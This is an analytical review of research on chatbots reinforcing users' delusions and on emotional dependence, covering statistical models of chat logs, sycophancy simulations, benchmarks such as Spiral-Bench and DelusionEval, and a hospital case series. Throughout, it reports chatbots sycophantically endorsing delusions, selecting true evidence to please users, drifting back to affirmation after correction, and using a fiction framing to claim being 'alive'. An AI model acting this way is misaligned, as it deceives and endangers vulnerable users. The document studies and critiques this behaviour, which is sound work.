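### What one message does

Suppose nobody has endorsed anything for a while. The average baselines, −2.56 for the chatbot and −2.87 for the user, give a 7.2% chance that the chatbot's next message is an endorsement and a 5.4% chance that the user's is. One party then sends a single endorsing message. The next table shows the effect through each pathway separately, as if that pathway were the only influence.

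| One endorsing message from | Chance of endorsement by | Before | First turn after | Second turn | Third turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Chatbot | 7.2% | 12.2% | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| Chatbot | User | 5.4% | 8.8% | 6.6% | 5.9% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 7.2% | 16.6% | 13.7% | 11.8% |
| User | User | 5.4% | 10.8% | 9.1% | 8.0% |

For the first entry, the user's message has a strength of 2.57. One turn of decay multiplies this by exp(−1.48), or 0.23, leaving 0.59. Adding that to −2.56 gives −1.97, which corresponds to a chance of about 12%.

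From the second turn on, the chatbot affects the user more than the user affects the chatbot. Mehta and colleagues call the user's influence strong but short-lived and the chatbot's longer-lasting. They are right about duration, but the strengths of 2.57 for the user and 1.27 for the chatbot exaggerate the initial difference. By the first reply, the user's influence has lost three-quarters of its strength, and the two effects are nearly equal, at 0.59 and 0.53. The extreme cases are better evidence that users can have a strong momentary effect. The user's influence on the chatbot was above 2 log-odds, which multiplies the odds of endorsement more than sevenfold, for 3.5% of messages, compared with 0.8% in the other direction.

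The user's average effect on the chatbot is also by far the least certain number in the model. The 95% confidence interval for its strength runs from −3.16 to 8.31, compared with 0.98 to 1.55 for the chatbot's effect on the user. Mehta and colleagues describe influence along all four pathways as significant, but the interval for the user's effect includes zero. At the low end, an endorsing message from the user would lower the chatbot's chance of endorsing on its next turn to about 4%, and at the high end it would raise that chance to about 34%. The estimate is so uncertain because there were only 19 participants and the effect differed enormously between them.

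This is the opposite of what one might expect, since a chatbot's reply clearly depends on what the user has typed. Studies of ordinary conversations support influence in both directions. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) uses WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT, and finds that users and ChatGPT each shift towards the other's writing style, with ChatGPT shifting further on every measure. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) describes an analysis of 1,319 WildChat conversations with GPT-4o in which the chatbot adapted mostly in response to the user's first message, while users converged on its language gradually. The delusional logs show a similar contrast in timing. These findings concern style rather than belief, and someone can pick up a chatbot's phrasing without believing what it says.

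### Testing whether the chatbot affects the user

To test for a feedback loop, Mehta and colleagues refitted the model without the pathway from chatbot to user. In this restricted version, users influence themselves and the chatbot, but the chatbot influences only itself. This fairly represents the idea that a chatbot merely reflects a delusion the user already has.

They compared the two versions by log-likelihood, which measures how probable a model makes the observed labels. The full model scored −128,602 and the restricted one −130,106. Twice the difference is the likelihood ratio statistic, about 3,008. The full model has three extra parameters for the missing pathway (its average strength, how much the strength varies between people, and its decay). If the pathway had no effect, a statistic above about 16 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The observed value is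 far above that, so the restricted model fits significantly worse.

A large statistic can reflect a small effect when it is computed from many messages. Averaged over the 180,921 user messages, the extra pathway raised the probability that the model gave to the correct label by a little under 1%. Most user messages contained no endorsement and were easy to predict with or without the pathway, so the effect could still be substantial at the moments that matter. But the 3,008 figure measures how confident one can be that the pathway helps prediction, and is little guide to how much harm the chatbot did.

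This reasoning is called Granger causality, after the economist Clive Granger. One series of events "Granger-causes" another if its past helps predict the other's future, even after accounting for the other's own past. The chatbot's earlier endorsements pass this test. Despite the name, a series can pass without causing the other. A falling barometer helps predict rain even if you know whether it rained yesterday, but it does not cause the rain.

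In a chat log, the user's state of mind could confound estimates of influence. Imagine a user who has not slept and opens with a private ritual phrase, as several of the participants did. The labeller misses its meaning, the chatbot explicitly endorses the belief, and the user then states it outright. The statistical model will count this as the chatbot influencing the user, although the user was just as convinced at the start. The chatbot's reply serves as a second, clearer measure of what the user already believed. With a kappa of only 0.40 for user endorsements, there must be many cases where a second measure would help.

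This is unlikely to explain the whole result, since it would be strange if a chatbot telling someone he has changed the course of physics had no effect on him. But it makes the size of the effect uncertain, and more messages of the same kind wouldn't settle it. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that they had no experimental manipulation and say that inducing episodes like these would be unethical. Experiments can still vary the chatbot in simulated conversations.

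The result bears on two of the tests for attributing a failure to the pair. It is good evidence of reciprocity across these 19 people, but only partial evidence on the prediction test, because Mehta and colleagues evaluated the models on the same logs they had used to fit them, and every log came from someone who was harmed. They showed that the exchange helps predict the user's next message, but not that it helps predict who will be harmed.

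### Would the delusion have developed anyway?

Some psychiatrists and psychologists doubt that chatbots create delusions. They think a person who is becoming psychotic will build a delusion from whatever is available, so the technology of the day shapes its content but doesn't cause it. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, call the chatbot cases "a contemporary presentation of familiar psychopathology", like the older delusions about radio and television. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* gives examples involving technologies that came between television and chatbots, including patients who felt that their smartphones were reading their thoughts or that social media was choosing content to harass them.

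The scale of chatbot use makes this view more plausible than it seems from individual stories. OpenAI has reported that 0.07% of its users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Augustin and colleagues calculate is about half a million people. Some of them would have fallen ill anyway, and daily users who fall ill will probably talk to the chatbot about their delusions.

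The logs also give this view some support. Fifteen of the 19 participants mentioned at least five times that they had, or believed they had, a mental disorder. This evidence is limited because the label covered self-diagnosis and conditions such as ADHD, and people who checked ten of the positive labels confirmed only six. The researchers had no medical records, so the study can't show how many of the 19 were well beforehand.

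Carlbring and Andersson accept that interactivity may change the risk, since a chatbot can collude with a delusion. Hudon and Stip take a similar position in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (2025). They suggest that chatbots may shape the onset or structure of psychosis in a vulnerable person, but they make no causal claim. Augustin and colleagues reply to the historical argument by distinguishing delusions about a technology from delusions that someone builds by interacting with it. They leave open whether the second kind involves a new mechanism or a stronger form of an old one.

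The comparison of models resolves part of this disagreement. Knowing what the chatbot has just said helps predict whether the user will express the delusion in his next message, which it shouldn't if chatbots affect only the delusion's content. A defender of the radio analogy therefore has to attribute the result to some hidden third factor, such as the sleepless night, or accept that the chatbot affects when and how often a user voices the belief.

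But he can accept that and still maintain that the user would have become deluded without the chatbot. The study measured influence that fades within a few messages, which might take only minutes to exchange. Whether the user would have developed a delusion anyway depends on what would have happened over months without the chatbot. Chat logs don't contain that information, so even a perfect estimate of the chatbot's effect on the next message wouldn't settle the question.

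Mehta and colleagues suggest an answer between the two. They cite a 2004 study in which 11% of healthy adults scored higher for delusional ideas than the average inpatient with psychotic symptoms. On that account, patients differ from other people more in how preoccupied, convinced and distressed they are than in whether they have odd ideas. A chatbot might turn a harmless idea into an illness by keeping someone preoccupied with it and making them more convinced of it. If so, the idea came first, as the sceptic says, but the illness would not have followed anyway. This is only a hypothesis. Frequent endorsement is a reasonable sign of preoccupation, but the labels don't record how convinced or distressed anyone was.

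Individual cases would help, but they also tend to be ambiguous. Augustin and colleagues mention a published case of new-onset psychosis in which the patient relapsed when she returned to the chatbot. She had also stopped taking antipsychotics, so either change could have caused the relapse.

In the terms of the psychiatric debate, the logs provide moderately good support for treating the chatbot as a course modifier, but very little for treating it as a risk factor. Augustin and colleagues report a similar distinction between a chatbot amplifying existing symptoms and catalyzing new ones. A person judging a case can't tell from the log alone which applies.

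### The chatbot's influence on itself

The chatbot's influence on itself averaged 1.08 log-odds, nearly three times as much as either of the influences on the user. It raised the odds of endorsement at least sevenfold in about a quarter of all messages, whereas the user's influence on himself did so in less than 3%. Once it had risen, it also tended to stay up the longest, for about 17 messages, compared with nine for the user's influence on himself, eight for the chatbot's on the user and five for the user's on the chatbot. Mehta and colleagues describe the chatbot as a "flywheel" that keeps a delusion going after the user has started it.

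According to the fitted averages, a chatbot that has endorsed the delusion in every one of a long run of replies has an 81% chance of endorsing it in the next, based on its own past replies alone. The chance rises to 90% if the user has also endorsed it in every message. The user depends more on the chatbot than the reverse. After a similar run of his own endorsements, his chance of endorsing the delusion again is 53% based on his own past messages alone, and 74% if the chatbot has also been endorsing it all along.

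Some influence of this kind is expected, since a chatbot's earlier replies are in its context. Other researchers have found the same tendency in conversations that don't involve delusions. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) studies tasks that a user explains over several messages. By the last message the model has all the information it needs, but it may rely on guesses from its own earlier replies and give a different answer than if it had received everything at once. The paper calls this "self-anchored drift". *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can keep to the time period that a series of questions is about. As the series got longer, accuracy fell rapidly when the models had to rely on their own previous answers, and they did consistently better when the earlier answers in the context were correct. This happened in every family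 of models tested.

This evidence counts partly against attributing these failures to the pair. The chatbot's tendency to carry on with whatever it has already said can be described without mentioning the user. A developer can test for this tendency and try to train it away, as *Same Evidence, Different Answers* attempts to do. If it accounts for most of what keeps a spiral going, the usual picture, in which user and chatbot take turns encouraging each other, gives too much weight to the back-and-forth.

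One reason not to blame the model entirely, however, is that the average of 1.08 partly reflects how often chatbots endorsed delusions in the first place. Per message, the chatbot's influence on itself is only moderately stronger than the user's influence on himself (1.24 versus 1.01), and the half-lives are almost the same. The two averages differ mostly because the share of messages endorsing delusions was nearly twice as large for chatbots as for users, so the chatbots had more past endorsement to be influenced by.

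Another reason is that the pathway can include the effects of what the user did. One participant asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into many conversations. An instruction like that stays in the context and affects every later reply. In the statistical model, though, the user's influence fades within a turn or two, so a long run of endorsing replies will look like the chatbot influencing itself. The same goes for a role-play the user set up at the start, or for notes in the chatbot's memory. Some of what the study attributes to the chatbot alone is probably the lasting effect of something the user wrote, but we can't tell how much from labels that record only whether each message endorsed a delusion.

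The chatbot's influence on itself can sustain a run of endorsements, but it also doesn't explain how the run began. In this model, a chatbot with no recent endorsements and no influence from the user would endorse a delusion in about 7% of its messages, so either the user or chance would have to start a run. Once a run has started, the chatbot's endorsements can also influence the user, whose replies can influence the chatbot in turn.

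On the most reasonable reading, the delusion's subject and the initial push towards it came from the exchange and may be attributable to the pair, but the failure to stop is much more attributable to the model. The DelusionEval tests support this division. They replayed real histories to newer models, and some models behaved far better than others after exactly the same conversations. A chatbot can evidently decline to endorse a delusion even when the conversation history it is given contains a long record of endorsement.

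The study provides little evidence about how a chatbot does that. It counted endorsements, so its model did not distinguish a reply that firmly corrected the user from one on an unrelated topic. Mehta and colleagues suggest studying the effect of refusals and corrections in later work. They also recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after sending a harmful message, which most existing tests don't do. They note that other researchers are trying to make chatbots more self-consistent. This is sensible when the earlier replies were sound, but it would make a delusional spiral worse.

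## Changing the chatbot or the user one at a time

To find out what would have happened with a different chatbot or user, researchers change one and keep the other as constant as they can. Most of these studies replace the person with a set of equations, a fixed script or a simulated user.

### A user who reasons perfectly

Chandra and colleagues simulated both the user and the chatbot with equations, so they could change one thing and hold the rest fixed. In each round, the user voices an opinion, the chatbot draws two pieces of evidence and reports one, and the user updates her belief. The sycophancy rate, π, is how often the chatbot reports whatever best supports her opinion, true or not. For example, if the question is whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, the evidence might be news headlines, each with a 3/5 chance of correctly suggesting that they are safe and a 2/5 chance of suggesting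 that they are dangerous. The researchers raised π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting.

The user assumes the chatbot is impartial. A headline suggesting danger has a probability of 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so it multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by 1.5. A headline suggesting safety divides the odds by 1.5, so only the difference between the two counts matters. She starts at even odds, and eleven more headlines suggesting danger than safety take her to 86 to 1, or 98.9%. A twelfth takes her to 130 to 1, or 99.2%, which is past the 99% at which a run counts as a catastrophic spiral.

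An honest chatbot will rarely take her that far, because each of its messages is more likely to support the truth than the falsehood. The chance that the falsehood ever gets 12 messages ahead is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. A sycophantic chatbot returns her own opinion to her as evidence. One message in favour of the falsehood makes her 60% sure of it, so she has a 60% chance of voicing it in the next round and receiving another. After three such messages the chance is 77%, and after six it is 92%. A chatbot with no preference for the falsehood can therefore leave half of all users certain of it when π = 1.

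### Two remedies that only partly work

One remedy is to stop the chatbot from making things up. Chandra and colleagues tested a sycophantic chatbot that could report only true evidence but could choose which piece to report. It caused fewer spirals than the chatbot that invented evidence, but the rate of spirals still rose with π, and the increase was already significant at π = 0.1.

When the user voices the falsehood, the chatbot can back it up if either of its two pieces of evidence supports it. The chance of that is 1 − (3/5)², or 64%, compared with 40% if it picked a piece at random. When she voices the truth, the chatbot reports evidence against it only if both pieces point that way, which happens 16% of the time. So at π = 1, once the user is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, the chatbot's true statements will on average make her surer. Three more misleading headlines than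 accurate ones are enough to take her past that point. A chatbot that looks up and cites real sources can therefore still mislead people if it chooses the sources to please them.

The other remedy is to warn the user. She then knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and exactly how it would choose its messages, but not how often it is sycophantic, so she estimates that rate, π, while judging the question. Spirals were much less common than for the unsuspecting user at every setting, but for π from 0.1 to 0.5 they were still significantly more common than with an honest chatbot. They declined from 0.6 upwards because sycophancy that frequent is easy to detect, so the user discounts what she hears and stays undecided. A moderately sycophantic chatbot is more dangerous to her because it is right often enough to be worth listening to.

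Some risk remained when both remedies were applied together, with spirals significantly more common than at baseline once π reached 0.2. The truthful chatbot was more dangerous for the informed user than the one that invented evidence, which Chandra and colleagues suspect is because selective truths are harder to detect statistically than inventions. For the unsuspecting user, the chatbot that invented evidence was more dangerous. Which chatbot is worse therefore depends on the user, as in the crossover example, although both the chatbot and the user here are mathematical models.

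Chandra and colleagues conclude that delusional spirals should not be blamed on lazy or irrational thinking. Their result does show that a user can end up deluded without having reasoned badly. The result also makes it less damning that Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks both came to suspect their chatbots of flattery and carried on, since the informed user is suspicious from the start, reasons perfectly, and still sometimes spirals.

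But the simulation doesn't show that real users reason well. Its user starts at even odds, which is sensible for an open question but not for the idea that a recruiter with no mathematical training has found a way to break modern encryption. If she instead gave the falsehood a 1 in 1,000 chance, she would need 29 net messages in its favor to reach 99% confidence. At first she would also voice the falsehood only once in 1,000 rounds, so a sycophantic chatbot would mostly reinforce the truth. Chandra and colleagues found that a stronger initial belief in the truth made spirals rarer overall, though the comparisons between chatbots stayed the same. The simulation therefore better explains how a user becomes certain about an open question than how she comes to treat an outlandish idea as one.

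The simulated user also has no other source of evidence, whereas Brooks had Gemini.

### Two copies of one model

Dohnány and colleagues used conversations instead of equations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played an employee whose team had not invited him to lunch and who thought this might be deliberate. Another copy played the chatbot. The researchers varied the employee's degree of paranoia and gave the chatbot one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that was merely inquisitive. They ran ten conversations of ten turns for each pairing, 300 conversations in total, and a third copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

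They then tested whether the paranoia in one party's message predicted the paranoia in the other's next message, controlling for the pairing, the point in the conversation and the speaker's own previous level. It did in both directions, with a coefficient of 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user. If the coefficients are in rating points, a user message that was one point more paranoid was followed by a reply about 0.45 points more paranoid than expected.

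The first figure is better evidence than the second. The simulation uses a real chatbot, so the chatbot's tendency to follow the user's paranoia shows how such models can behave, at least under those personas. But GPT-4o-mini simulates the user, and it tends to go along with a conversation in much the same way whichever part it plays, so the 0.374 may show only that one language model is suggestible to another.

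A larger simulation wouldn't solve this problem. A person can type an alarming thought while half doubting it, or believe one and not type it, but a simulated user's "belief" is only the text it produces. It also doesn't lose sleep or have a brother who challenges what it believes. In one test in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user agreed to seek help, called a crisis line, travelled by ambulance and arrived at hospital, apparently chatting to ChatGPT in real time throughout, and ChatGPT responded positively.

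Mehta and colleagues point out that tests with simulated users rest on implicit theories of how users behave. If the prompt tells the model playing the user to become steadily more deluded, its doing so can't be evidence that people would. Dohnány and colleagues accept that their simulations provide little evidence about human thinking and present them as groundwork for later tests.

### The same user with different chatbots

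Simulated users are more useful for comparing chatbots, because every chatbot can face the same imperfect imitation of a person. The AI researcher Sam Paech built Spiral-Bench in 2025 to make such comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, the test consists of 30 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a model called Kimi-K2 plays a trusting, open-minded "seeker". The subjects include conspiracy theories, AI consciousness and inventing new theories, according to Kirgis and colleagues. GPT-5 grades each reply for behaviours such as pushing back, escalating and reinforcing a delusion. The Decoder reported early results in which GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, scored above 86 for safety, while DeepSeek-R1-0528, from a Chinese company, scored 22.4.

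GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the top scorers, which is a concern. Kirgis and colleagues partly address it, because their human graders agreed with GPT-5 more closely than they did with each other. The seeker also improvises, so a chatbot that encourages it early on will face wilder messages later. The test therefore keeps the seeker's instructions the same but not its messages.

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by scripting the user's side in full. A clinician wrote 16 scenarios of 12 messages each, in which a user moves from loneliness or curiosity to a fixed delusion and then to acting on it. The researchers ran all 16 with eight models, and another model scored the replies from 0 (challenging the delusion) to 2 (validating or elaborating on it). The average was 0.91. Claude Sonnet 4 scored lowest, at 0.26, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored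 highest, at 1.34. Claude suggested professional or social support in an average of 4.56 of the six messages where that was appropriate, compared with 0.69 for Gemini.

Each scenario had two versions, one that stated the delusion and the intended harm openly and one that disguised them as ordinary requests. The models did significantly worse on the disguised versions. This is worrying for cases like Brooks's, where most of the messages looked like questions about mathematics.

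Scripted user messages stay the same whatever the chatbot replies, so a chatbot that would have talked a real person out of the idea at the fourth message gets no credit for the eight messages it would have prevented. *DelusionEval*, which replays real people's histories to newer models, has the same limitation because Moore and colleagues score each new reply but never add it to the conversation.

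In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026) sent three versions of ChatGPT single messages, some expressing psychotic symptoms and others serving as controls. Clinicians rated the replies without knowing which version had produced them. According to a JAMA Network news release, all three versions had high rates of inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to the psychotic messages. GPT-5 did better than the free product that most people used.

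The figure in PsyPost's headline, *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, presumably compares the free version's responses with its responses to control messages. The headline is easy to misread as saying that the free version was 26 times worse than the other two, which is very unlikely because the confidence intervals for all three overlapped. Tests that use single messages also leave out the long history that a spiral depends on. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier tests and uses a fixed script in which the delusion grows and comes to include the AI itself.

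The choice of model makes a large difference across these tests. This is good evidence that some chatbots would have acted differently, but the tests don't show how much harm a better model would have prevented, because they didn't put any person's beliefs at risk.

### The same model on another day

Kirgis and colleagues showed that a model's name is not enough to identify what a user was talking to. They took 14 of Spiral-Bench's opening messages and used Kimi-K2 to simulate the user. They tested GPT-4o and the chat version of GPT-5 through both the ChatGPT website, which ordinary people use, and the API, which programmers and most researchers use. Two people graded every reply in the resulting 56 conversations, each 20 turns long.

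On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5, weighted by severity. But GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. OpenAI described the API versions as matching the website. GPT-5 differed less between the two and behaved slightly worse on the website.

The test date mattered even more for GPT-5. In Spiral-Bench's original tests in August 2025, the chat version, accessed through the API, showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. When Kirgis and colleagues ran the same 14 openings in October, with the same instructions for the user and the same model name, the ratio had roughly reversed.

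The graders' scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41, so small differences in this study mean little, but a reversal this large is unlikely to be a grading error. Neither the user nor the pairing can explain it. Something had changed on the company's side, so the reversal is evidence for attributing the behaviour to product decisions. An investigator who tests a chatbot months after an incident may therefore be testing a quite different system under the same name.

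*DelusionEval* suggests another precaution, which is to rerun the old model as well as the new one. In the original conversations, about 64% of which came from GPT-4o, 86.2% of the chatbot's replies showed behaviour in the "delusional" category. When Moore and colleagues gave the same histories to GPT-4o again, the figure fell to 50.3%. With GPT-5.4 it fell to 15.6%, so about half of the improvement that seemed to come from changing the model came from running the test again.

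Moore and colleagues expected some fall because they had selected these stretches for being harmful, and unusually bad replies tend to look better on a second attempt. They add that the replay left out any memory or standing instructions the original chatbot may have had. Anyone who gives Brooks's messages to a newer model should therefore also give them to the old model several times, and compare the new model's replies with those reruns.

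### Models released in 2026

Newer models usually do better, but not on every measure. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo on delusional behaviour (50.3% against 32.3%), and GPT-5.4 did much better than either. A model can avoid endorsing a delusion and still fail to protect the person who has it. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, was among the best on delusional behaviour, but it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

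Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. In one case, a larger Qwen model wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story it was "alive" through the user's love. Treating the conversation as fiction allowed the model to continue it.

The broadest evidence comes from Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. The simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about real conversations to make these users more realistic. Newer models responded significantly better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with less clear situations, such as role-play and creative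 writing about suicide. Au Yeung and colleagues had found the same weakness with disguised requests a year earlier.

*Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) reports a smaller experiment using simulated users and several models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. A model correctly criticised claims it had affirmed in conversation when it saw them on their own, so it didn't lack the knowledge. When told partway through a conversation to be honest, it explicitly disagreed with the claims, but it drifted back to affirming them within a few turns once the user resumed.

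Luthra's best explanation, which he hasn't tested, is that a brief correction can't outweigh the model's earlier agreement in the context. That fits logs of real conversations, where the chatbot's earlier messages strongly influence its later ones. If he is right, a test that counts a single good reply as a success will miss the problem.

### Different chatbots with different users

Studies that compare chatbots but include only one kind of user cannot estimate an interaction effect between chatbot and user. Spiral-Bench and Kirgis and colleagues vary the subject of conversation, but their user is always the same trusting seeker. Dohnány and colleagues vary both personas, but use only one model to play them.

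A comparison between tests suggests that they are missing something. In *AI Induced Psychosis*, Hua (2025) tested 11 models with nine personas, played by Grok-4, whose mental health deteriorated over 12 messages. Claude Sonnet 4 did very well, as it did with Au Yeung and colleagues' scripts, but it did badly on Spiral-Bench. Hua guesses that this is because his personas were visibly under stress, for example after a divorce or losing a job, while Spiral-Bench's seeker was merely curious and excited. Using Kimi-K2 to play his personas made no apparent difference. When he pasted messages from both tests into Claude's website, the seeker's messages drew wild replies and his personas' messages did not.

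These quick checks point to a real interaction between model and user, but they don't settle whether to attribute the failure to the pair. If Hua is right, a tester can predict that Claude Sonnet 4 puts people at risk when they seem well and are enthusiastic about a big idea. The failure would then be a weakness of the model, and Brooks would have been the kind of user it affected.

Au Yeung and colleagues' results contain a similar reversal. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best overall of the eight models they tested, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the worst. But in the disguised version of a scenario called "The Turing Test", Claude scored 1.11 for confirming the delusion and Gemini only 0.22. They ran each model through each scenario once, so the reversal could be chance.

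*AI Psychosis* (2026) tested several models with two groups of simulated users. Delusion-related language increased over the conversation in one group (average slope 0.021) and decreased slightly in the other (−0.018). The two groups remained clearly separated with every model, so the kind of user mattered regardless of the chatbot. However, these slopes measure what the simulated users write, which is the part of the conversation that a simulation represents least well.

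The following studies cross several models, or versions of one, with several kinds of user or user message.

| Study | Chatbots | Users | Main limit on estimating the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 9 models | 30 simulated users, three conversations per pairing | Rates the chatbot's conduct, not harm to a person |
| Transluce | 77 model variants | Simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania | All the users are in some kind of crisis |
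| *AI Psychosis* | Several models | Two groups of simulated user | The outcome is the simulated user's own language |
| Hua | 11 models | Nine personas | He chose some personas because they drew bad replies |
| Au Yeung and colleagues | 8 models | 16 scripts | One conversation per pairing, so chance and interaction are mixed |
| Shen and colleagues | 3 versions of ChatGPT | Psychotic and control messages | Single replies |
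| Moore and colleagues | Newer models from several companies | Histories from 18 real people | Single replies, and every person had reported harm |

Weilnhammer and colleagues used the most suitable design, because they repeated each pairing and varied the users systematically. Their statistics imply a share of about 12% for the interaction, which is still the most useful estimate. No study in the table assigns real people to different chatbots and follows what they come to believe.

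### Patients at one medical centre

Hospital records can show which real people have problems with chatbots, although nobody has controlled which chatbot they used. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for notes that mentioned AI, kept those of patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read them. That left 73 patients. In 28 of them, chatbot use had apparently made the psychosis worse, which the researchers called AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used a chatbot for something harmless, such as finding recipes.

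The 28 cases are 0.013% of all the patients, or about one in 7,700. The count is probably too low, because it includes only what clinicians noticed and wrote down, and many would not have asked about chatbots. The percentage also isn't the risk of using a chatbot, because the 215,712 patients include people who never used one and exclude users who never sought care. Bergson and colleagues say their figure converges with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But the two figures differ fivefold, and they count different things in different populations, so even an exact match would have meant little.

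Clinicians' impressions vary too. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, said in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that he had expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but it never came. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that clinicians at Vanderbilt began the study because they were seeing more patients with delusions related to AI. Both impressions are compatible with the count. Of the 28 cases, 24 came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, or about one a month at a large medical centre. A specialist might well notice that rate, but it is too low to be a wave. The timing doesn't show that GPT-4o was responsible, because chatbot use was also growing.

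Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of those with harmless chatbot use and 29% of those with delusions about AI alone. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people whose psychosis is just beginning are "hungry for answers" about their strange experiences, and so may be especially vulnerable to a chatbot that supplies them.

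This is plausible, but the records also allow other explanations. A clinician meeting a newly psychotic patient may ask more questions about recent changes, and so hear about the chatbot more often. The chatbot may have helped bring on the episode, or the patient may have turned to it because the episode had begun. Age is less likely to explain the contrast with harmless users, since the median ages were 27.5 and 29.

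A first psychotic episode also doesn't mean someone was previously well. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, including at least 14 of the 17 in a first episode. Some of that medication may have been for the episode itself, but 16 of the 28 had also been in a psychiatric hospital before, including at least five of the 17 in a first episode. The study can't show how much a chatbot raises the risk for a healthy person, because everyone whose notes the researchers compared had a psychotic disorder.

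Bergson and colleagues also classified the chatbot's role in each case. In 18 cases it was an "amplifier", worsening existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. In six it was the object of the delusion, and in three it was a "catalyst", bringing on new symptoms in someone previously healthy. One case fitted no category. These results support treating the chatbot as a course modifier more often than as a risk factor. However, the rating system has not been clinically validated, and the raters initially agreed on 83% of cases.

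The remaining category, "coauthor", was for chatbots that develop a harmful story with the user through repeated exchanges. It is the closest of the four to attributing failures to the pair, but the researchers placed no cases in it. Because they had only clinicians' notes and not the conversations, the lack of cases is less strong evidence against attributing these failures to the pair. Clinicians may record that a chatbot agreed with a patient, but they seldom record who introduced each idea. Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT could easily have looked like amplification in notes like those.

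## Judging emotional dependence on a chatbot

Allan Brooks's theory was false, and someone who knew enough mathematics could have shown him why. There is no such check on emotional dependence. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, note that research on AI advice has a fairly clear threshold, since a person relies on the system too much when he accepts a wrong answer. That threshold doesn't apply to comfort, which can't be wrong in the same sense. A widower who talks to a chatbot every evening may be getting through a bad year or giving up on everyone else he knows, and the chat logs could look much the same in either case.

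Many users also say the chatbot helps them. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to increasingly attached users, cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did, and several that link companion chatbots to greater loneliness. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study that sorted users of companion chatbots into types. One type, the "satisfied dependents", reported less loneliness but more problematic use. Whether they are better off depends on how one weighs the two.

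The judgment also depends on the chatbot's role. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, imagine a lonely and depressed user whose chatbot declines to discuss his personal life and suggests he look elsewhere. This is a sensible boundary for a maths tutor but looks like a malfunction in a wellness app.

Emotional dependence is easier to judge in extreme cases, but most cases are much less extreme. The simulated user in *CoMPASS* withdraws from other people and becomes almost totally dependent, which a chatbot should not encourage under any plausible view of companionship.

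### Reliance, overreliance and harm

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish emotional reliance, overreliance and relational harm, which people often confuse. Emotional reliance is turning to an AI for emotional support, and isn't a problem in itself. It becomes overreliance only when it is compulsive, exclusive or damaging to autonomy. Relational harm is a bad outcome that arises within or through the relationship with the AI, such as distress, loss of confidence or damage to a marriage. Overreliance and relational harm can each occur without the other.

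They drew on earlier research to list 14 conversational behaviours related to overreliance and 35 kinds of harm. They applied these lists to conversations that adult users of Character.AI and Replika, two services for talking to AI characters and companions, had donated to an earlier study. They excluded 41 transcripts that were purely role-play, which left 114 conversations from 110 people.

Three to five of the researchers labelled each conversation independently, turn by turn, and kept the labels that a majority accepted. They counted a problem the user described as relational harm only if the chatbot had caused or worsened it, or if it came from relying on the chatbot. Before discussion, their median agreement was 0.76 by Krippendorff's alpha, which is read much like kappa, so people can recognise these behaviours fairly consistently.

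At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' turns. Five conversations contained 61% of those turns.

The 63.2% is not the share of users who were overreliant. The two most common behaviours, treating the AI as a genuine companion and telling it about one's private life, made up 62% of all the labels, and both are roughly what a companion app is for. One user received the first label for asking a chatbot about its life as a spy. The behaviours closest to the definition of overreliance were much rarer. In five conversations users claimed that the AI met needs no one else could, in five they said they had no need to talk to others, and in one the user returned compulsively. Together these make up at most 11 of the 114 conversations.

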